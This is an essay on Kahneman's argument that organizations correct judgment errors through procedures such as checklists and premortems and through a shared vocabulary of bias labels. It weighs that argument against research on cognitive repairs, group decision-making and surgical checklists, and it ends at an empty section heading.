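# Kahneman on how organizations reduce errors of judgment: procedures and shared vocabulary

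## Kahneman's argument that organizations avoid errors better than individuals

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was an Israeli-American psychologist who studied how people make judgments and decisions. He and his collaborator Amos Tversky documented cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment that recur predictably in particular circumstances. One of their test questions describes a man called Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail, then asks whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People go by resemblance and ignore the fact that the United States has more than twenty male farmers for every male librarian. Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002 for research of this kind. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he presents the research to general readers through two characters. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as noticing anger in a face. System 2 is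 slow, effortful thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24. He stresses that both are useful fictions and that neither corresponds to a part of the brain.

Most of the biases in the book arise in System 1, which nobody can switch off. Kahneman compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, and can only learn to distrust that impression whenever lines have fins.

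In the book's concluding chapter, Kahneman reports that, apart from some effects of age, his intuitions were as prone to overconfidence and extreme predictions as before he studied these errors. He had become better at recognizing situations in which errors are likely, but had made far more progress with other people's errors than with his own. His explanation is that a person facing a big decision is stressed, busy and unwilling to take on more doubt, while an onlooker has attention to spare and is more open to information. He says this is why he wrote the book for "critics and gossipers". *Cognitive Bias and Education as a Public Good* (Caulfield, 2011) reprints the passage and likens the skill of recognizing errors to CPR training, because it is most likely to save somebody else.

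If onlookers see errors best, correcting an error takes at least two people and a way for the onlooker to be heard, both of which organizations can provide.

### Procedure

Kahneman makes the claim in a few sentences on page 418 of the US edition, most of which also appear in *Decision Making Processes and Routines* (2011), a blog post for executives. He writes that organizations avoid errors better than individuals because they "naturally think more slowly" and can impose orderly procedures. He adds that they can also give their members a distinctive vocabulary. Tim Koller, a consultant, recalls in McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* that he once asked Kahneman over dinner whether there was any hope for organizations, given how people behave. Kahneman answered that he was "much more optimistic about organizations than individuals".

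Kahneman's remark about slowness is the weaker part of his argument. He cites no study for it in the passage, and a committee can take three months over a decision without checking the reasoning. The power to impose procedures is a more substantial advantage. An individual who resolves to use a checklist has nobody to hold her to it, whereas a company can refuse to consider any proposal that arrives without one. But a company gains this advantage only if it uses that power.

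Kahneman names three procedures: checklists, reference-class forecasting and the premortem. Reference-class forecasting means predicting a project's outcome from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. The *Harvard Business Review* article *Before You Make That Big Decision…* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) illustrates it with a proposed factory. The team that wants to build the factory will usually estimate the time each step needs and add up the steps. This "inside view" tends to produce underestimates because the plan contains only the obstacles the team has thought of. The finance chief can instead look at how long several comparable projects took. An estimate made this way ignores everything specific to the new factory, but it may well be more accurate.

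A premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. In *Bias Blindness and How We Truly Think*, Kahneman describes a version in which the leader tells the team that the plan went ahead and ended in disaster, then gives everyone five to ten minutes to write a short history of that disaster. He thought its main value was social. As a team nears a decision, colleagues begin to treat doubt as a sign of disloyalty, and those with doubts go quiet. A premortem makes raising doubts part of everyone's task. Kahneman did not think it a panacea, and there was little evidence on it. The contributor who proposed the premortem for Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) knew of no systematic study of its use.

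Kahneman compares an organization to a factory that produces judgments and decisions. A factory controls quality during design, production and final inspection. The matching stages of a decision are framing the problem, collecting the relevant information, and reflecting on and reviewing the result. A fault in the framing is hard to repair later. A team that starts from "should we buy this company?" and never asks what else the money could do may collect excellent information about too narrow a question. Kahneman wants organizations to look for improvements at all three stages routinely, rather than wait for a disaster and then overhaul everything, as most do.

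### Vocabulary

Kahneman makes the argument about vocabulary at both the beginning and the end of the book. On the first page of the introduction, he imagines his readers at the office watercooler, talking about a colleague's investment or the company's new policy, and he hopes to give them better words for these conversations.

Kahneman's shared vocabulary consists of names for biases, such as "anchoring" and "halo effect", that people can use to point out recurring errors to each other. He compares them to the names of diseases. A physician who learns the name of a disease also learns its symptoms, likely causes, development and possible treatments, and the name links all of this knowledge. Similarly, when a handsome, confident speaker walks on stage, anyone who knows the term "halo effect" can anticipate that the audience will rate the speech more highly than it deserves.

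Labels make errors easier to spot, and observers, who are better placed to spot them anyway, start using the labels in conversation. Decision-makers come to anticipate this. Suppose a manager is about to fund a project mainly because its presenter impressed her. She knows that her colleagues have a name for this error and can imagine them using it next week, so she asks to see the cost figures first. She does this without being corrected, because she expects criticism. Kahneman thinks this expectation is a stronger motive for self-criticism than any New Year resolution to decide better.

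He designed the book for this purpose. Each chapter ends with a few invented remarks for readers to borrow, under a heading that begins "Speaking of". One from the first chapter reads, "He had an impression, but some of his impressions are illusions." In all three of that chapter's remarks, the speaker is diagnosing someone else. Kahneman told The Independent, in *We're blind to our blindness*, that he was no great believer in self-help and that the role of his book was "to educate gossip".

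It is less clear how strong he thought the effect would be. In the concluding chapter, which Leading Blog's *What Can Be Done About Biases?* (2011) excerpts in lightly adapted form, he asserts a "direct link" between more precise gossip and better decisions. He called the effect "indirect" when speaking to The Independent, and told TIME only that anticipating intelligent gossip "might help us". He presents the idea as his own judgment and reports no test of it.

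Kahneman adds that decision-makers will choose better when they trust their critics to be sophisticated and fair, and when they expect others to judge their decisions by how they made them as well as by how they turned out. Many workplaces don't meet these conditions. A manager who expects blame for any bad result, however sound her reasoning, has good reason to pick whatever option is easiest to defend, and sharper gossip will give her more reason to do so.

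### The twelve-question checklist

The *Harvard Business Review* article most fully describes what Kahneman wanted organizations to do. He wrote it with Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy at the University of Sydney, and Olivier Sibony, then a director at the consultancy McKinsey. It covers the most common decision executives make, whether to accept someone else's recommendation. The usual review covers the content of the proposal. Kahneman and colleagues add what they call decision quality control, a routine review of how a team reached its recommendation, done by someone independent of that team. The reviewer works through twelve questions, paraphrased here.

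| Whom or what the reviewer questions | Question | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | 1. Could self-interest have skewed the proposal? | Self-interested bias | Check with extra care for optimism |
| Herself | 2. Has the team fallen in love with it? | Affect heuristic (judging by liking) | Apply every other check strictly |
| Herself | 3. Did anyone on the team disagree, and did the others listen? | Groupthink | Seek out dissent, in private if necessary |
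| The team | 4. Does the case lean on one memorable success? | Saliency bias | Ask for more comparisons and test them |
| The team | 5. Did the team weigh credible alternatives? | Confirmation bias | Request more options |
| The team | 6. What would you want to know if you were deciding again in a year? | Availability bias | Keep lists of the data each kind of decision needs |
| The team | 7. Where did the numbers come from? | Anchoring | Re-estimate from another starting point |
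| The team | 8. Are you assuming that success in one area carries over to another? | Halo effect | Ask for further comparable cases |
| The team | 9. Are you attached to past decisions? | Sunk-cost fallacy | Look at the matter as a new chief executive would |
| The proposal | 10. Is the base case too optimistic? | Overconfidence, planning fallacy | Take an outside view |
| The proposal | 11. Is the worst case bad enough? | Disaster neglect | Run a premortem |
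| The proposal | 12. Is the team too cautious? | Loss aversion | Share the risk or remove it |

One of the article's running examples is about Devesh, a pseudonym for a real chief executive at a diversified industrial company. His business development team wants to buy a firm whose products would complement one of the company's lines. The company has just made several successful but expensive takeovers, and its finances are stretched.

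Devesh begins with self-interest (question 1). The people recommending the purchase may expect to run the new business, so he should consider whether they are building an empire. He should not ask them, since the question would sound like an attack on their integrity. The team has supported its case by comparison with a recent deal that went well (question 4), and Devesh can ask for descriptions of five other somewhat similar deals. When he asks about missing information (question 6), he learns that nobody has done legal due diligence on the target's patents. This matters because the aim is to extend a product line; it might matter little if the aim were to gain customers. When he asks about the numbers (question 7), he finds that the team forecast the target's sales by drawing a straight line through its past results. For the worst case (question 11), a premortem could reveal risks that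 the team has never experienced, such as key executives leaving because they dislike the new owner's culture.

Devesh approved the purchase after further due diligence exposed problems and lowered the price significantly. The article's two other executives also avoided trouble. These stories show how the method works, but they are weak evidence that it works in general. The authors picked them, all three end well, and nobody knows what the same executives would have done without the questions. For broader support, the article cites a McKinsey study of business investments.

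They set three conditions on its use. First, the decision should be important and recurring, like approving a research project or a midsize acquisition, because only such decisions justify a formal process. Second, the reviewer must be separate from the team. An executive who picks team members for their known opinions, or who shows her own preference early on, has in effect joined the team and can no longer judge its work. One sign of this is that people have begun to carry out the decision before anyone has made it. Third, the reviewer must go through all the questions every time. People are tempted to skip some because each one looks like common sense, and the authors cite surgeons' experience with checklists as a warning against doing so. They also advise companies to rotate the job of challenger, because an insider whose main task is criticizing colleagues soon loses political capital.

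The method doesn't address the decision maker's own biases. All twelve questions are about the recommending team, and Kahneman and his coauthors say that executives can do little about their own biases. When Devesh himself falls in love with a deal, somebody else has to ask the questions, and a chief executive may have only a board to do that.

### Does talking about biases help?

The article and the book seem to conflict. In the article, Kahneman and his colleagues observe that managers talk about biases far more than they used to, but that "talk alone will not eliminate them". In their experience, awareness of biases had done little to improve business decisions. A few months later, Kahneman published the book, whose declared purpose was to improve the way people talk about biases.

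The two can be reconciled if labels for errors help people judge others' work more than their own. Knowing the word "anchoring" does not stop a manager's own estimate from drifting toward the first number she hears, but it may help her notice that a team has based its budget on an old project's costs. The article supports this reading with its claim that people can use System 2 to detect System 1 errors in recommendations that others bring them, which applies the book's premise about onlookers to a meeting. Its checklist also pairs every question with a named error and a remedy. On this reading, vocabulary is part of the procedure, and the article dismisses only talk that is not tied to a review.

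That resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it. The article says that awareness had achieved little "at either the individual or the organizational level", yet better gossip should have had some effect in organizations full of bias-conscious managers. Kahneman could reply that the talk of 2011 was too vague, or that managers were busy examining themselves. A harder problem is that the book and the article rely on different kinds of pressure. Devesh can send a proposal back, whereas watercooler gossip influences a decision only if the decision-maker imagines it beforehand and cares. Nothing in the article depends on that happening. For the questions about self-interest and infatuation, it even tells the reviewer to keep the diagnosis to herself, which is hard to reconcile with a culture in which colleagues freely name each other's errors. The article therefore supports the use of labels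 by a reviewer with power over the outcome, but the book's hope about gossip remains a plausible guess.

### The army interview

Kahneman's confidence in procedure was much older than either text. In 1955, as a lieutenant in the Israeli army with a degree in psychology and mathematics, he had to design an interview for combat recruits. He told the story to Annie Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. The army's interviewers were bright young people who chatted with each recruit, formed an impression and gave a single score for how good a soldier he would make. Kahneman had been reading the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book on clinical and statistical prediction persuaded him not to trust intuition too far. He chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote a set of questions for each. Interviewers were to cover one trait and score it before going on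 to the next.

The interviewers hated Kahneman's procedure for assessing recruits. "You are turning us into robots," one of them told him. Facing a near-mutiny, he offered a compromise in which they would complete the six ratings his way, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

Results some months later showed that the new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. Surprisingly, the closing intuitive judgment did as well as the average of the six ratings, and added information that the ratings lacked. The army based the final score on both. Kahneman believed that it was still using the interview, with small changes, sixty-eight years later. The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman* also cites him as saying that the army found the system led to better assignments, so both accounts rest on his word.

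Kahneman attributes the result to when interviewers form an overall impression. In an ordinary interview, they form one within minutes and spend the remaining time justifying it, so most of the conversation adds very little. Scoring each trait separately delays the impression until they have evidence for it. The method worked even if interviewers couldn't name any bias or disagreed with the method, but it required someone with the authority to make them follow it, and even he had to bargain with them.

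In 2021 Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Noise*, a book about chance variability in judgments that ought to be identical, as when two interviewers score the same recruit differently. Kahneman told Duke that the procedure they recommend in the book is basically the one from the Israeli army, which is to divide the problem into parts, assess each part independently, and leave intuition until the end. He said they had found no better way. When an interviewer for Inquirer's *Why group discussions often make decisions worse* asked Sibony how people can reduce noise, he talked about organizations instead, saying that noise is their problem.

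## Heath, Larrick and Klayman on cognitive repairs

Thirteen years before Kahneman's book appeared, the business-school researchers Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman argued in "Cognitive Repairs", a 1998 paper in *Research in Organizational Behavior*, that organizations can make up for flaws in how their members think. They began by asking how people accomplish so much when psychologists had spent more than thirty years documenting errors of judgment. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair*, an article about the paper with comments from the three researchers, puts the question in a skeptic's words: "If we are so stupid, how did we get to the moon?" The researchers answer that an organization, NASA, got to the moon, not individuals.

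A cognitive repair is an organizational practice that compensates for a flaw in how individuals think. The flaw may remain, but the practice keeps other people from suffering its consequences. Heath, Larrick and Klayman contrast such practices with motivational repairs, such as bonuses, which make people work harder. They think most companies focus on motivation and overlook cognitive repairs or use them badly.

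Larrick (2004), in *Debiasing*, a handbook chapter on reducing bias, concludes that motivating people through incentives and accountability achieves little unless they already have the skills to do better. Trying harder can even backfire. Psychologists widely recommend a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people ask themselves why their first judgment might be wrong. According to Schwarz (2007), the more people try to do this, the more convinced they often become that they were right. People who struggle to find reasons against their view may take that difficulty as a sign that there are few good ones.

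### Flaws and the practices that repair them

People tend to stop looking for the cause of a problem as soon as they find a plausible one. Workers at Toyota learned to counter this by asking "Why?" five times. If a machine stopped, the first answer might be that an overload blew the fuse. The second might be that the bearing was short of lubrication, and the third that the lubrication pump was not working properly. A worker who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse without repairing the pump, and the machine would soon stop again.

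The method does not specify which answer to accept at each step, so managers who are quick to blame individuals can ask five questions and still miss the cause. For example, a worker could say that the bearing ran dry because a mechanic forgot to oil it, and the inquiry might end with a reprimand. Moore, Morris and Sim (1998), in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, describe this as a common bias in organizations, which blame an accident on "human error" and then change the employees instead of the technology or the working environment. They trace the bias partly to how people replay an accident in their minds, looking for the small change that would have prevented it.

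A second flaw is that people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck. Wall Street traders have a saying against it: "Don't confuse brains and a bull market." In a rising market, most traders make money, including the bad ones. The saying prompts a trader to ask how everyone else did before she congratulates herself.

Familiarity also narrows what people see. Someone who has worked beside a machine for years may no longer notice that its guard is loose. At the tire maker Bridgestone, up to a dozen people from different parts of the factory would spend a few hours watching others work, which the company called a "kokai watch". In one four-hour watch, a dozen people found 63 potential dangers with a new machine. That is about one danger for every 45 minutes of a person's time, which seems efficient, although Chicago Booth does not report how many an ordinary safety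 inspection would have found.

Motorola dealt with the same flaw by restricting who could serve on the cross-departmental teams that evaluated new products. Nobody who had served on one team could join another that was evaluating a similar product. This rule excluded the people with the most relevant experience, but it kept the new team from copying the old one's recommendation. Motorola still used the former members' knowledge by having them review the new team's work afterward. Kahneman's quality control also keeps the reviewer apart from the team, but Motorola went further and separated one team from the next.

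### Which repairs people use

A repair has to work, and people have to adopt it. Heath and his coauthors describe several ways repairs differ, and most involve a trade-off between these two requirements.

Simple repairs, such as slogans and short routines, are easy to remember and change little as they spread, but they are less accurate than complex repairs such as formal statistical analysis. A trader who follows the traders' saying will take less credit for her gains, but she won't know how much less to take. If her portfolio gained 20 percent in a year when the market gained 18, skill can account for only about two points, and she would need more years of data to tell whether even those were luck. Anyone can repeat the saying, but few traders will do that analysis unless they are made to.

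A domain-specific repair is written for one kind of work, while a domain-general one applies almost anywhere. The general repair covers more cases, but people have to notice that it applies. With a specific repair, the situation reminds them. A trader in a bull market hears the words "bull market" all day, which brings to mind the saying about not confusing a bull market with brains. The saying would do little for a shop manager, even though she is just as likely to mistake a good year in retail for her own talent.

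Repairs can also come from the top of an organization or from the people doing the work. Managers and consultants can draw on expertise that front-line workers lack, but workers are often suspicious of their proposals. They doubt that outsiders understand the job, and a new procedure from above seems to imply that they have been doing it badly. Workers don't take the same offense at repairs they devise themselves. Heath, Larrick and Klayman compare these repairs to lawyer jokes, which lawyers feel entitled to tell. An employee who invents a rule against her own department's mistakes admits to the mistakes but also gets credit for fixing them.

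Finally, some repairs are social and work through interaction, while individuals apply others alone. A private rule takes up nobody else's time, but the person making the error has to remember it when she feels sure of herself. In a kokai watch, only one of twelve people needs to see the danger, but the exercise takes up the other eleven people's time and fails if whoever sees the danger chooses not to mention it.

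Heath, Larrick and Klayman predict that many of the most successful repairs will be simple, domain-specific, social and home-grown. They note that these differ sharply from the recommendations in the academic literature on statistics, economics and decision analysis.

Their examples support this prediction only in part. The traders' saying fits it best. The Five Whys is simple, but Heath, Larrick and Klayman class it as domain-general. Motorola's rule is a ban that the company imposed. Disney's "Gong Show", at which employees presented ideas and heard immediate reactions from colleagues of every rank, was also the company's initiative.

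The examples also come mostly from large, well-known companies, and Heath, Larrick and Klayman offer them as illustrations, without controlled tests. Nobody counted the slogans that traders ignored or the factories where group observation found nothing. The moon landing is no better evidence, because NASA also had an enormous budget and thousands of excellent engineers, and in 1986 the same agency launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its fatal flight. Klayman grants that "organizational intervention can make problems much worse".

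Later research has not filled the gap. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias and found only two that dealt with group decisions. They sorted the experiments by how each intervention works and did not record who had devised it, so their review cannot show whether home-grown repairs work better. Balarezo, Foss and Nielsen (2024) have revived the idea under the name "organizational repairs", but their paper is also theoretical.

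### Imposed and home-grown repairs

Kahneman's proposals have two of the four predicted features. His bias labels are simple, and they are social, because colleagues use them on each other. The proposals lack the other two features, because the labels are general and come from academic psychology, and management requires the twelve-question review.

The case for home-grown repairs is that people use them. Suppose a construction firm's estimators keep forgetting how long permits take. The term "planning fallacy" helps an estimator only if she recognizes her own spreadsheet as an example of it, but she will remember a departmental rule to "add the permit months" whenever she types the word "permit". In a later chapter that supports this argument, Larrick credits statistical models, decision analysis and computerized support with significant improvements in judgment, but finds that people resist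 such tools and have difficulty adopting them. He writes that successful debiasing methods often rely on cognitive repairs, which help people turn a principle they can recite into a habit.

The first argument for imposing repairs is that people never notice some of their errors. When a machine stops, workers know something is wrong, and they can see within days whether a new routine has helped. A company that overpays for an acquisition may not find out for five years, and by then it can blame the economy, so the deal team has little chance to learn a useful saying from the experience. Some errors also benefit the people who make them. A team that hopes to run the business it wants to buy is unlikely to invent a rule against empire-building. Kahneman's reviewer has to consider this kind of self-interest first.

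Practices that insiders develop can also go untested for a long time. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting judgment correctives in national security intelligence*, examine the standards by which intelligence analysts judge good work. These standards developed haphazardly under the influence of prominent insiders, who had keen psychological insights but little idea of how to translate them into testable hypotheses. An analyst may find such a standard familiar and respectable without knowing whether it makes her forecasts more accurate.

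Domain-general methods also have some support. Steven Spear's *Capability 2*, a book chapter based on his work with experienced Toyota managers, attributes their speed in diagnosing problems to a few simple, well-practiced frameworks that they could apply broadly, rather than to a large stock of remembered cases. Sellier (2019) found that the benefits of general training against bias carried over to a business case that participants did not know was a test. But both findings concern people who had practiced a method or taken a course, so they offer little evidence that a label helps someone who has met it once in a book.

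The choice between the two kinds of repair probably depends on how quickly people find out that they were wrong. When mistakes are frequent and visible, as on a factory floor, the people doing the work can develop repairs and discard the useless ones. But if results are slow and ambiguous, as in strategy, they get too little feedback to do this, and someone has to bring in a method from outside. In Kahneman's army example, interviewers rarely learned how a recruit turned out, and the improved interview came from outside, over their objections.

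An imposed procedure can also draw on local knowledge. Management can require the data lists that the twelve-question review calls for, and the people who have handled previous acquisitions are best placed to write them.

### Whether managers agree that an error is an error

Both accounts assume that managers will recognize a bias as a fault once someone points it out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested that assumption in *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives* (2000). He sent questionnaires to about 650 middle managers in three public and three private organizations, including an insurance company and federal agencies concerned with national security. The 259 who responded described their political views, their beliefs about human nature and their tolerance for ambiguity. They then rated fictional managers who made decisions in different ways.

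One fictional manager, J.M., took a "no-excuses" approach, judging employees by their results and accepting only extreme circumstances as an explanation for failure. Psychologists would suspect him of the fundamental attribution error, which is attributing a person's behavior to character when the situation explains it just as well. Managers with traditionally conservative views rated him more favorably than others did, as did managers who disliked ambiguity. The link with conservatism disappeared once Tetlock controlled for three beliefs: that most people look for what they can get away with, that it is important not to let others take advantage of you, and that managers more often excuse the guilty than blame the innocent.

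Given these beliefs, J.M.'s approach is reasonable. If employees often invent excuses, a manager who is known to reject them will hear fewer, though she will sometimes blame an innocent person. She accepts that risk, so being told that she has committed the fundamental attribution error will not trouble her much. The managers also disagreed about overconfidence. Conservatives and libertarians both thought relatively well of a manager who considered overconfidence less dangerous than underconfidence, even in private deliberation, where there are no subordinates to impress.

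The managers disagreed about remedies along similar lines. Traditional conservatives preferred a small, close-knit leadership that decides efficiently over one that exposes its proposals to criticism from all sides. Kahneman's premortems and search for dissent belong to the second style. He also wants people to judge decisions partly by how they were made, and libertarians were the most hostile to this idea. They had read about a purchasing department whose employees were safe if they followed the rules, even when they overpaid. One manager said, "That's how you get $1000 toilet seats."

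Tetlock also interviewed 26 of the managers, and their remarks are relevant to the prediction about home-grown repairs. Those who distrusted long analysis had many sayings, such as "Time is money" and "Hamlets don't inspire confidence", while those who favored more deliberation had fewer. These sayings are simple, memorable and popular with the people who use them, even though they encourage the overconfidence that a cognitive repair should correct.

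The study is limited because the managers were reacting to short descriptions of imaginary people, and Tetlock did not observe whether they accepted or resisted any real procedure. He also chose the interviewees mainly for their unusually well-defined political views. For the scenarios about biases and accountability, his statistical models explained 11 to 29 percent of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

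Tetlock suggests that some of these disputes are about facts and others about values. How often employees invent excuses is a factual question, and good evidence might change a manager's mind about it. How bad it is to blame someone unfairly, compared with being taken for a fool, is a question of values, and he expects evidence to have little effect on it. In the interviews, managers rarely separated the two kinds of question. When challenged, most conceded that their style had drawbacks but insisted that it avoided the more common and more serious error.

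## Evidence on whether organizations correct errors or add to them

Kahneman and the researchers behind cognitive repairs expect organizations to remove more errors than they add. The journalist Clive Crook doubted it. In *To Err Is Human*, his otherwise delighted review of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for strategy+business, he noted that Kahneman asserts the claim briefly and "doesn't go into detail". In Crook's experience of working in companies and the civil service, for every bias that thinking in groups corrected, groupthink invented or amplified another. Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its unity instead of examining its decision.

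Kahneman later gave the skeptics some support in an interview at a Wharton business conference (dated April 7, 2016, in Wharton People Analytics' *2016 Conference Program*). Knowledge at Wharton reports that he had expected to be awed by decision-making in companies that must make profits to survive, but was not. He spoke of the "folly" in large organizations and their "stupid procedures". At one financial institution, he had asked team leaders how far two professionals would differ if they assessed the same case. Most guessed 5 to 10 percent, but the actual difference was 40 to 60 percent, which nobody in charge had noticed. Experienced staff varied as much as novices.

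This is consistent with what Kahneman wrote in 2011, since his remedy was again a procedure, like his army interview. But management imposes stupid procedures with the same authority as good ones.

### When groups amplify errors

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than thirty experiments that directly compared individuals with groups, covering fifteen biases. Group amplification, in which the joint judgment is more biased than the average member's, was the most common result, but it did not predominate. Groups were more likely than individuals to let money already spent influence a decision. They were less prone to the fundamental attribution error and slightly less prone to hindsight bias. Three experiments on whether wording affects choices produced three different results. Seven of the fifteen biases had been tested this way in only one study each, so a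 simple tally of the results supports few conclusions. Kerr and colleagues instead examined how groups combine their members' opinions.

Suppose five people vote independently on a proposal and the majority decides. The group errs when at least three members err. If each member has a 0.3 chance of erring, the probability of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 0.132, because there are ten ways to pick the three. Four errors add 0.028 and five add 0.002. The group therefore errs about 16 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one member alone. If each member has a 0.7 chance of erring, the same calculation gives 84 percent. Majority voting amplifies whichever tendency the members have, so it can add to errors that most people make, including some cognitive biases.

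The calculation assumes that the members err independently. Suppose that in one decision out of five, all of them read the same misleading memo and decide wrongly, while in the other four each independently errs 12.5 percent of the time. Each member still errs 30 percent of the time overall, but the group errs 21 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. If the members always made the same mistakes, the group would err as often as each member does.

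A majority can also magnify the influence of something that should be irrelevant, such as a defendant's looks. If jurors vote to convict attractive defendants 45 percent of the time and unattractive ones 55 percent, five-person juries deciding by majority would convict 41 and 59 percent, widening the gap from 10 points to nearly 19. If the evidence is so weak that jurors vote to convict only 5 and 15 percent of the time, the juries would convict 0.1 and 2.7 percent, narrowing the gap to less than 3 points. In an experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe, looks changed the conviction rate by 12 points among individual jurors and 18 points among four-person mock juries. This supports Crook, because companies tend to settle obvious cases lower down and send the close ones to a committee.

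Real groups also argue before they decide. If an answer is demonstrably right, as in arithmetic, one member who sees it can often convince the rest. But a wrong answer can be just as convincing. In one experiment, researchers tested people individually and then in groups of four for the conjunction error, which is rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. When three of the four had avoided the error on their own, the group still made it 58 percent of the time. Even groups whose members had all avoided it made it 37 percent of the time.

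Discussion may also fail to bring out what the members know. Collins's *Group decision making* describes an experiment in which groups chose a student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favored a worse candidate, groups rarely chose the best one, although the members together had all the information they needed.

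Working together also makes people more confident. The psychologists Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, and Medical Xpress (2012) reports that those who worked with a partner were surer of their answers and took less advice from others. This cancelled any advantage of having a partner. Confidence is also a poor guide to who is right, because it tracks what most people think, according to an abstract quoted by Bownds (2012) in *Further work on when two heads are better or worse than one*. When most people are wrong, following the more confident partner makes the decision worse.

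Groups do better when their members judge separately first. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) combined decisions by different people in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting. Pooling reduced the differences in accuracy and in how readily people gave one answer rather than another. Organizations can easily pool judgments in this way, which a person working alone cannot do. But pooling won't remove a bias that all the experts share.

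*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive, such as thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they decided as equals or under a leader. This is evidence against Kahneman if the claim is that groups correct biases simply by being groups, but it is weaker evidence against the procedures he recommended, because these groups did not use them.

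Kerr and colleagues offer some support for a shared vocabulary. They recommend teaching principles of sound judgment widely, because a majority that accepts a principle is likely to determine the group's decision. In a five-person vote, one well-read critic would lose to four untrained colleagues, but training that cuts each member's chance of error from 55 to 45 percent cuts the group's from 59 to 41 percent.

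### Adding a second reviewer

In Kahneman's decision quality control, a reviewer examines a team's proposal before it is approved. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) summarizes work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the drawbacks of such arrangements. In their simplest hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if two people approve it in turn.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones, and they err independently. Requiring both to approve cuts the share of bad proposals accepted from 30 percent to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), but it also cuts the share of good ones accepted from 80 percent to 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mix of good and bad proposals submitted. The table takes 100 proposals and assumes that a good one gains as much as a bad one loses.

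| Proposals submitted | Reviewers | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, 50 bad | One | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | Two in series | 32 | 4.5 | 27.5 |
| 70 good, 30 bad | One | 56 | 9 | 47 |
| 70 good, 30 bad | Two in series | 44.8 | 2.7 | 42.1 |

The second reviewer helps slightly when half the proposals are bad but hurts when most are good. If a bad approval cost ten times what a good one gained, she would be worth having in both cases. But if she trusts the first reviewer, wrong approvals stay at 30 percent and her review only delays the decision.

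Sah suspects that long chains of approval are especially likely to reject new ideas, because reviewers have few comparable cases and tend to reject what they can't assess. When photocopying became feasible, almost every large office-equipment company failed to see a market for it. Xerox saw one and could go ahead without the other companies' approval. An organization that counts only the bad projects it approved won't notice when it rejects good ones.

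### Surgical checklists

The checklist is the most thoroughly studied procedure on Kahneman's list, and most of the research comes from surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped three times to confirm items aloud: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. They confirmed, among other things, the patient's identity, that antibiotics had been given within the past hour and the sponge count. Team members also had to give their names and roles.

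The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The result did not depend on any single hospital or on whether an observer was in the operating room. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could account for part of the improvement. The hospitals had also offered a local leader for the project and the support of their management. Even with this support, only 57 percent of patients received all six of the basic safety measures the researchers tracked, up from 34 percent before the change.

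In 2013, *Surgical checklists*, a paper on the human side of their use, described evaluations as "overwhelmingly positive" but noted problems in practice. A year later, Urbach and colleagues published *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The province had pushed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist, and the study compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, even with more than 200,000 operations in the sample.

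The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die, so there was less room to reduce deaths. In the wealthier half of the 2009 hospitals, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant either. The results on complications are harder to reconcile, because the rate fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent at those wealthier hospitals and hardly changed in Ontario. The Ontario researchers used administrative records, which may omit complications that trained data collectors would catch. A more worrying possible explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for. Hospitals in Ontario could comply with the mandate on paper, while the eight pilot hospitals had people on site whose job was to make the checklist work.

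Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test by randomizing the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. This result makes it hard to attribute the benefits of checklists solely to weak study designs, but most of the literature uses such designs. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review from October 2024, covers thirteen studies, none of them randomized. Five compared outcomes before and after adoption, one was longitudinal and seven followed cohorts of patients.

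A checklist can save lives when the people using it take it seriously, but ordering them to use it may not be enough. Applying this evidence to the twelve questions for executives requires a further inference, because whether a team has fallen in love with its proposal can't be checked as definitively as a nurse's sponge count.

### Investment decisions and premortems

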